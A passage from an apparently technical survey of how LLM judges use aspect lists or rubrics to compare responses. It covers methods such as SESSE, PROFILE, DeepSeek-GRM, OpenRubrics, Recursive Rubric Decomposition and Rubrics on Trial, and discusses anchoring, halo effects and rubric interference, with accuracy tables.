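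On SHP, 14 discovered features reached 65.8% accuracy and the hand-written ones 65.9%. On Bai and colleagues' dataset, the hand-written features were clearly better, at 68.9% against 65.5%. With 50 discovered features, accuracy rose to 67.9% on SHP and 68.1% on Bai and colleagues' dataset. Automatic discovery could therefore replace the experts, but on the second dataset it needed more than three times as many features to approach the accuracy of their list.

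One likely reason is that the method looks for features that describe responses rather than explain why people prefer them. For example, knowing that a response is about cooking helps a model predict its words, but it doesn't help a judge choose between two recipes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from labelled pairs instead. A model proposes principles that might explain the choices, and the method groups and tests them, then keeps those that let a judge reproduce the original labels. This connects the list directly to preferences, but also to the annotators' biases. If they tended to pick the longer response, "is longer" will look like a good principle.

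Even a thorough search may leave part of a preference unexplained. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, pooled criteria from four discovery methods and used them to predict real choices, such as which papers a conference accepted or which stories readers upvoted. They compared these predictions with those of a model trained on the full texts. The criteria captured at least 85% of the preferences people shared in code, math, law and journalism, but 61% to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. Spangher and colleagues also estimated the value of criteria their search had missed, so a longer search would probably not close the gap.

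### Mining the judge's own errors

A judge that already does well without a list might need help only where it makes mistakes. Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026) built a list on this principle at Apple in *SESSE*, which stands for sketch, expand, sort, summarize and evaluate.

SESSE runs a holistic judge on a set of labelled pairs and collects the pairs on which the judge disagrees with the label. The judge then turns these errors into conditional questions of the form "If this condition holds, which response better satisfies this property: A, B or NA?", where NA means that the question doesn't apply. SESSE sorts the questions into 25 groups by meaning. Within each group, it ranks them so that each question differs as much as possible from those before it, which lets a developer keep only the first few without losing much variety. Finally, a model writes one general condition for each group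 and merges groups that are nearly the same. All this happens once, before the judge sees any new pair.

To judge a new pair, the model first picks the groups whose general condition fits and then answers their questions one by one. The response with more votes wins, and NA votes don't count. In an invented example for the padlock request, the question "If the user asks for instructions, which response gives steps to follow?" gets A. "If the method could open someone else's property, which response is more careful?" gets B. "If the responses contain code, which code is correct?" gets NA, so the result is a tie.

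Lee and colleagues used 1,985 pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, to build the lists and another 1,000 to test them. They left ties out of SESSE's accuracy and reported the holistic judge's accuracy on decided and tied pairs separately, in percent:

| Judge | Holistic, decided pairs | SESSE, decided pairs | Share of ties | Holistic, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5 | 93.3 | 3.5 | 69.5 |
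| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0 | 82.0 | 2.6 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8 | 66.3 | 21.3 | 66.7 |

Splitting lowered accuracy for all three judges, though the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was not statistically significant. Leaving out the ties understates SESSE's disadvantage, because the holistic judge did better than chance on those pairs. If a coin flip decided each tie, SESSE would trail the holistic judge by about 2 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 6 points with each of the others. With ten questions per group, SESSE needs about 282 model calls for each pair, while the holistic judge needs one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did just as well with two questions per group, which takes roughly a fifth as many calls.

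A better list didn't help the weakest judge, Qwen2-VL-7B. With questions from Gemini 2.5 Flash's list, its best accuracy was again 66.3%, apparently because it answered the questions poorly regardless of their source. Some errors are also hard to turn into questions. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the losses on coding and reasoning to this problem, since a vote on a property can't replace running the code or checking a derivation.

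In return, SESSE offers a record of votes, which can help explain a disagreement. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, SESSE and the holistic judge disagreed on 48 pairs, and in nearly half of these, most questions received NA. The researchers conclude that the two responses in these pairs were practically equivalent. But many NAs could also mean that the list had no question about the quality that decided the label, and the votes alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

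### Checking a list against human choices

People who write a list choose qualities that they believe matter. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, developed PROFILE, a method for checking such beliefs against actual choices. It covers 13 factors, including length, fluency, coherence, made-up content and whether a response answers the core question. For each pair, PROFILE determines which response shows more of a factor and whether that response was also the preferred one. The factor's score is

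$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D + T}$$

where $C$ counts the pairs in which the preferred response shows more of the factor, $D$ those in which it shows less, and $T$ the ties. If people prefer the longer response in 70 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in 30, length scores 0.4.

On summaries of Reddit posts, the aspects with the highest human scores were keeping the intent of the original (0.596) and matching its level of formality (0.594). Using words that don't appear in the original scored −0.167. These raters tended to prefer the summary with fewer new words, though someone writing a list for summaries might well include fresh wording as a virtue. For replies to questions about academic life, the highest score was only 0.248, for answering the core question. Without ties, this means the preferred reply did better on that aspect in about 62% of the pairs where the two differed. No single aspect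 explains much of such a preference, so a short list can easily miss most of it.

PROFILE calculates the same scores for models. The better models resembled people when judging responses but not when writing them. When GPT-4o judged summaries, its ranking of the factors had a correlation of 0.822 with the human ranking, where 1 means identical. Oh and colleagues also asked models to write responses that would deserve each grade from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o almost always made its higher-graded summaries longer. The ranking based on these summaries had a correlation of only 0.156 with the human ranking. How a model writes is therefore a poor guide to which aspects belong on its list.

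The factor scores show which qualities correlate with a preference, not which ones cause it. Longer summaries usually contain more facts, so PROFILE can't separate a preference for length from a preference for facts. The scores can still help correct a judge. Oh and colleagues told two weaker judges about a factor that they weighed differently from people. On 200 pairs each, agreement with human choices rose from 52.9% to 57.8% for one judge, about ten pairs, and from 65.1% to 66.4% for the other, fewer than three. Guidance on a randomly chosen factor had almost no effect. CriterAlign, a judge covered in a later section, also learns its guidance from disagreements with people.

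Agreement between judges is no substitute for this kind of check. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the parts of a list on which five judges disagreed most, without human labels. On SummEval, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that sharing only the structure of a rubric restored 62% of the total agreement between judges. Judges may agree because they share a list, even if the list is bad.

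### What a fixed list gains and what it misses

A fixed list is practical to check because people can test it once on labelled data and then rely on the result for similar pairs. Thomas and colleagues tried this by randomly splitting their 3,000 documents in half 1,000 times. Each time, the prompt that did best on one half beat the plain prompt on the other. That result holds for documents of the same kind, but a list for a new kind of task needs a new test.

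SESSE's results show how much an aspect can hurt accuracy on prompts it doesn't suit. Its safety questions raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 75.9% to 91.5% on requests that a model should refuse. On harmless prompts that seem dangerous but that a model should answer, accuracy fell by 27% of its earlier value. The judge had applied the safety questions to these prompts too. In SESSE, the judge can avoid this when it picks the groups or later by voting NA, but both depend on the judge identifying that a question doesn't apply.

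A fixed list also can't include a requirement that occurs in only one prompt. If a user wants a poem about a padlock without the letter "e", a list for poems may cover imagery and rhythm but not the missing letter. Lail and Markham had a category for prompts with such exact instructions, and they used a sentence to tell the judge to check every explicit constraint. Accuracy in that category was 34.0% without the sentence and 32.1% with it, a difference small enough to be noise. The sentence didn't list the constraints, so the judge still had to find them in each prompt.

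## How aspects are generated while judging

A judge can generate its aspect list for each prompt as it judges, so that the list covers requirements that occur only in that prompt. In *Branch-Solve-Merge* (Saha and colleagues, 2023), an early method of this kind, a model proposes aspects for the user's question, assesses the responses on each aspect separately, and merges the results into a verdict. Later methods kept this sequence but tried to improve the list, some by training a model to write better ones and others by revising each list before the judge uses it.

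### What the generator sees

The model that writes the list, called the generator here, can work from the prompt $x$ alone or from the prompt and both responses:

$$a \sim p(a \mid x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad a \sim p(a \mid x, y_1, y_2)$$

Here $a$ is the aspect list, and $\sim$ means that the model samples it. DnA-Eval generates its lists the first way, and SC² generates its online lists the second way.

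A generator that has read neither response has no preference between them, so it cannot choose aspects to suit one. Reading both may help it find the decisive difference, or may lead it to choose aspects that justify a preference it has already formed. Only experiments can show which happens.

In an invented example, a user writes, "I take warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. Response A recommends a low dose of ibuprofen with food, suggests rest and ice, and advises seeing a doctor if the knee still hurts after a week, but it never mentions warfarin. Response B warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol instead, but gives no maximum dose.

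A fixed list for medical questions might contain accuracy, completeness, clarity and advice on when to see a doctor. A list generated from this prompt might include warning about bleeding, naming a safer painkiller and telling the user to check with a pharmacist.

| Point on which the responses differ | Fixed list | List generated from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't mention the bleeding risk | Lowers A's score only if the judge thinks of the interaction while scoring accuracy or completeness | Has its own question, which A fails |
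| B gives no maximum dose | May lower B's score for completeness | Has no question about it |
| A says when to see a doctor about the knee | Raises A's score | Has no question about it |

With the fixed list, a judge that overlooks the interaction would probably prefer A, the dangerous answer. The generated list makes that mistake much less likely, but only because its generator identified the interaction. The generated list also omits two points that a generator could have added after reading the responses.

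### Lists written with and without responses

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, tested a compromise in which the generator reads responses to the same prompt, but not the two that the judge will compare. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote four sample responses. The generator wrote an aspect list with or without seeing these eight responses, and the same model then judged the pair.

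They used two benchmarks. JudgeBench has difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and the test covered 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses. The other, PPE Preference, has about 10,200 human choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| How the judge decides | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
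|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| List from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| List from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |

Seeing sample responses raised accuracy by 9 to 24 points. Even so, the judge did better without any list in three of the four settings, including both tests on human preferences.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because of how responses are scored. The lists consist of yes-or-no conditions, so two responses can easily get the same score, and a response wins only if its score is strictly higher. If ties counted as errors, they would help explain how a list could push accuracy below 50%.

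The sample responses may also have supplied the answers. In one published example, a trick question about how many apples are left today, the first aspect states the correct number. The instructions forbid aspects that answer the question, but they also recommend including the fact to check, as in "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa". A generator that reads a correct solution from a stronger model can therefore pass it on to the judge.

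A further test supports this explanation. With GPT-4o as the generator, Shen and colleagues varied the source of the samples for their full method (see the section on RRD below). With equal weights on all aspects, accuracy on JudgeBench was 70.0% with samples from both models, 66.6% with Gemini's alone and 57.4% with GPT-4o's alone, compared with 55.6% for GPT-4o without a list. Much of the gain therefore depended on Gemini's responses. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the variety of reasoning styles, but the same result would occur if Gemini solved more of the problems.

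The experiment doesn't test whether a generator rationalises, because the generator never read the pair. One could test this by rejudging pairs that a holistic judge got wrong, using two aspect lists, one written from the prompt alone and one written after reading the pair. If the second list led to the original error more often, this would suggest that the generator was choosing aspects to fit its first impression.

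### DeepSeek-GRM writes principles before its critique

Developers can train a model to write aspect lists instead of relying on a prompt. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model (GRM). The model reads the prompt and all the responses, writes a set of principles, critiques the responses, and scores each one from 1 to 10.

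Before training it, the researchers tested whether principles help at all. They compared judges without principles, with principles the judge had written itself, and with filtered principles. The filtered set contained only principles that had led GPT-4o to scores matching the correct label. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows on a set of difficult chat pairs and a set about following exact instructions:

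| Judge and test set | No principles | Own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o, exact instructions | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, exact instructions | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

A judge's own principles helped in only one of the four cases. Filtered principles always helped, but the filter used the correct labels, which a judge doesn't have for new pairs. The last column therefore shows what a better choice of principles could add, not what a judge can achieve by prompting. For Gemma, some of the improvement may also come from principles written by a stronger model.

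The researchers trained the model to write principles like the filtered ones without seeing the labels. In the first stage, models produced several sets of principles, critiques and scores for each labelled example. The researchers discarded attempts that didn't give the best response the highest score, and examples on which every attempt succeeded. They trained Gemma-2-27B on the rest. In the second stage, the model generated its own attempts and received a reward of 1 when the best response scored strictly higher than every other, and −1 otherwise.

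This reward depends only on the final scores, so a principle that led the model to the right verdict gets the same reward as one the model wrote to justify a verdict it had already reached. Higher accuracy after training would therefore not show that the model had stopped rationalising.

One observation from the first stage bears on that concern. When the models rarely got an example right, Liu and colleagues added the correct choice to the prompt. With this hint, the model sometimes took shortcuts in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. It seems that a model may examine the responses less carefully when it knows which one should win. But the researchers supplied the verdict, and the shortcuts were in the critique, not the principles.

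DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same responses several times with new principles each time. The final score of response $i$ is the sum over $k$ attempts:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

With eight attempts, the total can range from 8 to 80, so ties are less common than with a single score from 1 to 10. The researchers shuffle the responses before each attempt to reduce order effects. They also trained a second model to recognise faulty principles and critiques, and they use it to guide the vote. They report that DeepSeek-GRM outperformed existing methods on RewardBench, PPE and RMB, three benchmarks for reward models, and that judging repeatedly could help more than using a larger model. These gains come from the training and repeated judging as well as the principles, so the earlier comparison is better evidence about the value of the list.

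### OpenRubrics learns from pairs but writes from the prompt

A generator can also learn from differences between responses without reading the pair it will help to judge. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response and asked it for two kinds of aspect. "Hard rules" are requirements stated in the prompt, such as a length limit. "Principles" are more general qualities that explain why the chosen response is better. The researchers kept a list only if a judge using it also preferred the chosen response.

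They then built Rubric-RM from two copies of Qwen-3-8B, training one to write these lists from the prompt alone and the other to judge with them. The judge can store a list and reuse it whenever the same prompt comes up.

The general-purpose prompt for making the training lists doesn't allow aspects that mention a concrete fact or topic. For the warfarin question, "warns about bleeding" would have to become something like "warns about risks specific to the user's situation". The broader aspect applies to more questions, but the judge again has to recall the interaction by itself.

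Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% on ten test sets, while an untrained Qwen-3-8B that wrote a list and then judged with it averaged 57.7%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, Rubric-RM scored 68.3% after training on science data, and the untrained model scored 51.8%. These large differences combine the effects of a better generator and a better judge. Testing the trained generator with the untrained judge, and the untrained generator with the trained judge, would separate the two effects.

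A comparison between commercial models comes closer to isolating the list. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% when it judged directly and 71.3% when it used a list from GPT-4.1 mini. Neither model received further training, though the second model may have contributed knowledge that the judge lacked. The benefit was also very uneven (accuracy in percent):

| Test set | Direct judgment | With a generated list | Difference |
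|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 13.2 | 42.5 | +29.3 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 63.4 | 79.6 | +16.2 |
| InfoBench | 72.9 | 82.2 | +9.3 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 71.2 | 79.2 | +8.0 |
| IFBench | 60.4 | 66.2 | +5.8 |
| PPE, exact instructions | 59.2 | 61.0 | +1.8 |
| FollowBench | 81.7 | 83.2 | +1.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 70.3 | 71.4 | +1.1 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 67.2 | 67.9 | +0.7 |
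| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 89.6 | 79.6 | −10.0 |

The first two sets account for about 70% of the total gain. Without them, the average gain is 2.3 points. Lail and Markham's general sentence about checking constraints had no clear effect in the precise-instructions category. A generated list can include each constraint, so the judge doesn't have to find them. However, the two experiments used different judges, and 13.2% is an unusually low starting point. On ordinary chat, where prompts probably contain fewer explicit requirements, the list made the judge clearly worse.

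Liu and colleagues give an example from the difficult chat set in which a user asks for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judges without generated lists chose a longer response that broke the limit. Rubric-RM had the limit on its list as a hard rule, checked it first and chose the shorter response. It was also faster than all but one of the judges it was compared with. It judged 100 examples in about 131 seconds, while the fastest judge took 26 seconds and the others took between 170 and 383 seconds.

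### ARJudge checks some aspects with code

A model may check a requirement badly even when it is on the list. For example, language models often miscount words. *Learning to Align Multi-Faceted Evaluation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARJudge to handle such requirements. ARJudge writes several questions about the user's instruction and chooses, for each one, whether to compare the responses in prose or write a short Python program. If the user asked for a poem without the letter "e", a program could check each response with a single search.

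The researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on about 25,000 examples to write the questions and analyses. GPT-4o wrote the training questions using three sample responses as a reference, but ARJudge learned to write questions from the instruction alone. The researchers tested each program in the training data on sample responses and had a model check that its output matched the question. A second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, without this training, reads all the analyses and gives the verdict.

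ARJudge averaged 77.7% on five sets of pairs, against 72.5% for Qwen2.5-7B judging directly and 80.4% for GPT-4o. Most of its advantage over Qwen comes from LLMBar, where it scored 68.2% and Qwen scored 52.6%. LLMBar includes responses that fail to follow the instruction but have misleading strengths, such as an engaging tone. On the other four sets, ARJudge led Qwen by an average of 2.6 points.

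A list of questions about the instruction could well help a judge resist an engaging tone, but this comparison can't establish that because ARJudge also has extra training, code and a second model call for the verdict. Xu and colleagues report that the code analyses raised accuracy on following instructions by up to 11.1% over text alone, which is more direct evidence for checking by program than for generating a list.

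### Recursive Rubric Decomposition, step by step

The methods above use a list as soon as the generator has written it. Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), the full method of Shen and colleagues, revises the list first, using the eight sample responses. It has four steps:

1. **Write an initial list.** The generator reads the prompt and the eight samples and proposes yes-or-no aspects, 7.4 on average for the JudgeBench prompts.
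2. **Split broad aspects.** If more than two of the eight samples satisfy an aspect, it does little to tell good responses apart. The generator then proposes two narrower aspects. For the warfarin question, "warns about bleeding" might lead to "explains that both drugs affect bleeding" and "lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care".
3. **Filter the results.** RRD drops an aspect if it favours a response from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over one from GPT-4o. It also drops an aspect if a model finds that it contradicts another one or that another covers at least 70% of its meaning.
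4. **Set the weights.** Aspects that tend to give the same results receive less weight, so that the judge doesn't count one quality several times.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. The lists for JudgeBench grew to about 20 aspects by the third round.

The argument for these steps rests on an upper bound for the probability that the judge picks the wrong response:

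$$P(\text{error}) \leq \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma w}\right)$$

Here $w$ contains the weights, $\mu$ describes how strongly each aspect points towards the better response, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes the aspects' errors and how much they occur together. This form assumes that $\Sigma$ is the same whichever response is better. Useful new aspects increase the numerator, and aspects that make the same mistakes increase the denominator.

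If all $m$ aspects are equally informative, have equally large errors and have the same correlation $\rho$ between them, they are worth only as much as

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 aspects are worth about three independent ones, and no number of further aspects can raise this above 3.3. A long list therefore gains little if its aspects keep failing on the same pairs.

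RRD can estimate $\Sigma$ without labels, but not $\mu$, because knowing which way an aspect should point requires knowing which response is better. It therefore uses the weights

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2} \mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Suppose that two of three aspects have a correlation of 0.8, the third is independent, and all three vary equally. The third gets a weight of 1, and the other two get about 0.75 each. Together the related aspects then count as 1.5 instead of 2. Even two perfect duplicates would still count as 1.4, so the filter for overlapping aspects remains important.

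The next table adds the steps to the initial list, with accuracy in percent:

| Version | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial list with samples | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| With splitting and filtering, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| With weights chosen by a model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| With correlation-based weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

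Splitting and filtering together added 2.3 to 6.5 points, and the correlation-based weights added another 2.5 to 3.7. The second row adds splitting and filtering at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Splitting might do harm without the filters, or it might add little once the filters have removed the worst aspects.

The PPE results are more dependable than the JudgeBench results because the PPE test is much larger. On JudgeBench, the 3.2-point gain from splitting and filtering with GPT-4o amounts to 11 pairs. The gain also depends on when RRD stops. With equal weights, accuracy was 68.6% when RRD stopped after 5 rejected proposals, 67.4% after 10, 70.0% after 15 and 66.3% after 20. The researchers used 15, the best of the four on this same benchmark. At 20, the revised list did slightly worse than the initial one. With correlation-based weights, accuracy varied less,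 from 71.4% to 73.3%.

A published example shows how splitting can produce aspects that conflict with the user's request. A user asks for the shortest possible sales email for a service that makes online shops load faster. The initial list has seven aspects, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on unnecessary technical detail. The final list has 30. One still concerns brevity, but others require case studies, an analogy, statistics and the names of specific technical methods, so an email that met them all could hardly be short.

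Shen and colleagues also warn that the weak-model filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, since a stronger model may not be more cautious, briefer or more likely to refuse. They advise developers to switch off or adjust the filter in such cases.

### Rubrics on Trial tests each aspect on synthetic pairs

RRD splits an aspect when too many responses satisfy it, but an aspect that few responses satisfy may still be irrelevant. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether satisfying an aspect makes a response better. The method starts with an empty list for each prompt. A model proposes a new aspect or splits an existing one, and the method accepts the result only if it passes two comparisons.

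In their example, a user asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is a prime number. The list already contains "selects 29", and the model proposes "checks the options in at least two separate reasoning steps". The method proceeds as follows:

1. A model writes a response $a^+$ that satisfies the whole list and the new aspect. It then edits this response as little as possible to make $a^-$, which violates only the new aspect. Here, the edit removes all the reasoning and leaves a bare answer.
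2. A model writes the best response it can that satisfies the list but violates the new aspect. This is $b^-$, which explains in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. The model then edits it to make $b^+$, which uses two steps.
3. A judge compares the responses in each pair. The method accepts the aspect only if $a^+$ beats $a^-$ and $b^+$ beats $b^-$.

The proposed aspect passes the first comparison because a bare answer is worse than an explained one, but it fails the second because the one-step explanation is just as good as the two-step version. The first comparison can mislead because the edit damages the response. The second shows whether a response can be good without the aspect.

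Yang and colleagues first tested whether a model can identify the better of two aspect lists more accurately by comparing responses written to satisfy them than by comparing the lists themselves. They added a plausible but harmful aspect to an existing list and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash identify the better version. On HealthBench, its accuracy was 40% when it compared the lists and 91% when it compared the responses. On RubricBench, the corresponding figures were 72% and 84%. A model can apparently miss a harmful aspect in a list but detect its effect on a response.

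In the main test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the lists for every method except those with specially trained generators. GPT-4.1 mini checked the aspects. All aspects had equal weight, and ties received half credit. The table below gives average accuracy in percent. JudgeBench and RM-Bench have four sets each, and the last column averages these eight sets and the difficult chat set. Chasing the Tail is another method that revises lists using strong responses.

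| Source of the list | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Difficult chat | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation from the prompt | 68.1 | 73.5 | 73.3 | 71.1 |
| Trained generator from OpenRubrics | 63.3 | 69.6 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| RRD with equal weights | 73.5 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 71.5 |
| Chasing the Tail | 77.0 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 76.0 |
| Rubrics on Trial | 79.4 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 79.2 |

Direct generation did much better here than in Shen and colleagues' tests. The newer generator and the half credit for ties could both have contributed. RRD barely improved on direct generation overall, because it gained on JudgeBench but not elsewhere. On the safety pairs in RM-Bench, RRD scored 76.4% and direct generation 86.1%. This fits the warning about caution and refusals and suggests that RRD works best on questions with a correct answer. However, Yang and colleagues were testing a rival method and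 left out the correlation-based weights that had given RRD its best results.

The trained generator from OpenRubrics also fell behind direct generation, though it beat it by 2.4 points on the chat set of RM-Bench and 3.8 points on the coding set. The generator is much smaller than many current models and was used here without the judge trained alongside it. The result casts doubt on whether training a small generator is better than prompting a strong model, but it doesn't show that Rubric-RM as a whole fails.

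Further tests support the two comparisons in Rubrics on Trial. Average accuracy fell from 79.2% to 77.3% when Yang and colleagues removed the first pair and to 76.1% when they removed the second. It fell to 74.3% when the method compared the text of the lists instead of responses, and to 73.4% with a single round of revision. But all the methods in the table use lists, so the results don't show whether the same models would have done better with a holistic judgment.

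Rubrics on Trial also relies on holistic judgment to build its lists, since a model decides which synthetic response is better. If that model likes long answers, aspects that reward length can pass both comparisons. The paper also notes that the model may misjudge responses it can't verify, such as complex code. On the JudgeBench coding set, the method scored 68.5%, only 1.4 points above direct generation.

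The method needs many model calls. If a list has five aspects and a model proposes a sixth, the method needs one call for the proposal, four to write the responses and two to compare them. Checking the four responses on all six aspects takes another 24 calls if each check of one response on one aspect takes its own call. That makes 31 calls for one proposal, even if every response passes at the first attempt, and the method can run for ten rounds. Accuracy levelled off in later rounds while the number of calls kept rising. A developer can use the same list to judge many responses to the same prompt. For a prompt with only one pair to judge, nearly all of these calls go into making a list that the judge uses once.

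## Scoring the responses on each aspect

The developer of a judge decides whether the model assesses all the aspects in one call or makes a separate call for each, and whether it scores each response alone or compares the two directly. Either decision can change the result, even if the aspect list, the model and the responses stay the same.

### One call or many

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and everything it has written so far influences what comes next. If it scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ on all $n$ aspects of a list $a$ in one call, the probability of the scores is

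$$P(s_1, \dots, s_n \mid a, x, y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, a, x, y)$$

With a separate call for each aspect, it is

$$P(s_1, \dots, s_n \mid a, x, y) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid a_i, x, y)$$

In the first case, a score can depend on the earlier scores and on the rest of the list. An earlier score can pull a later one towards it, which is called anchoring. There can also be a halo effect, where an impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. Psychologists first described this effect in human raters. For example, a teacher who enjoys an essay's style may also overrate its factual accuracy.

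Scoring each aspect in a separate call prevents anchoring between aspects, because no call includes the scores from the others. Some halo effects can remain, because each call still includes the whole response. For example, a confident tone could raise the accuracy score even in a call that covers only accuracy.

### Anchoring and halo effects

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) ran an early test of anchoring in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*. They had GPT-4 score the news summaries in SummEval on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one output. GPT-4's scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for the human experts' scores, so GPT-4's second score added almost no information to its first.

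Anchoring may not explain the whole difference. The experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations with other scores. The comparison also lacks GPT-4's scores from separate calls, which might have been closely correlated too.

A second experiment changed only the position of coherence in the output. When GPT-3.5 scored coherence first, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.400 with the experts' scores. When it scored coherence second, third and fourth, the correlations were 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368. This is better evidence that earlier scores interfere with later ones, but the drop in correlation is small, and newer models have replaced both judges.

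Later models still respond to scores in their prompts. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told eight judges that a text was a revision and gave them a score that the earlier version had supposedly received. The researchers had picked that score at random from below 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its ratings most, by 0.71 points on average, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed. In a test with one model and one scoring task, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the information reduced the effect, though the warning did improve classification accuracy in a separate experiment on company data. The main experiment presented the score as an earlier verdict on the same text, so it doesn't show that a judge's score for clarity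 would affect its score for accuracy.

Halo effects are harder to measure because good texts tend to be good in several ways, so accurate scores on different aspects also correlate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 judges that scored essays, therefore measures the correlation that remains after allowing for real differences in quality. The judges averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The audit compared them with two groups of trained human raters, and the group with the stronger halo effect had a value of 0.26. Four judges had higher values and eight had lower ones. The audit found no credible evidence that the judges had a stronger halo effect than people, but it leaves the question open because the result depends on how the scores are calibrated.

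### How a verdict depends on the rest of the list

Anchoring and halo effects make scores more alike, but a list can also change verdicts in other ways. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a study by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, compares a judge's verdicts on the same aspects with and without the rest of the list.

On medical conversations from HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same yes-or-no verdict in both modes for 88.7% of aspects, but all the verdicts on a response matched only 36% of the time. These figures are consistent, because if 11.3% of verdicts changed at random, a list of nine would stay the same about a third of the time. When the models repeated an evaluation, their verdicts matched at least 98% of the time, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the changes.

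The changes became larger as the list grew. On science questions scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's scores in the two modes was 0.20 points with two aspects and 0.36 with eight. Shuffling the list also changed the scores, and all of Qwen3-14B's scores for a response stayed the same only 26% of the time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports similar results for six judges scoring stories and news summaries. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and aspect, the score depended on the aspect's place in the list.

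In one published example, Qwen3-14B scored an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged them in separate calls. When it scored both in one call, it gave 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality. A halo effect would have moved the scores closer together, so something else must have caused the change.

A stable verdict isn't necessarily a correct one. The researchers also measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench, in percent:

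| Judge | Separate calls | One joint call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0 | 81.5 |

The two smallest judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they judged all the aspects at once. They may have benefited from reading related aspects, which can clarify what a vague one means. But GPT-4.1 is itself a model, so the table can't show which mode is closer to human judgment.

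The researchers also developed a training method, SARA, that makes joint verdicts more like separate ones. The model judges the whole list at once, while a slowly updated copy of the model judges one aspect at a time. Training moves the model's word probabilities in its analysis of each aspect towards those of the copy. On the science questions, agreement between Qwen3-14B's joint and separate verdicts rose from 76.8% to 90.0%. Qwen3-8B also became more consistent on HealthBench, but its joint verdicts' agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Training a judge to match its separate verdicts also teaches it the mistakes in those verdicts.

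### Current judges in both modes

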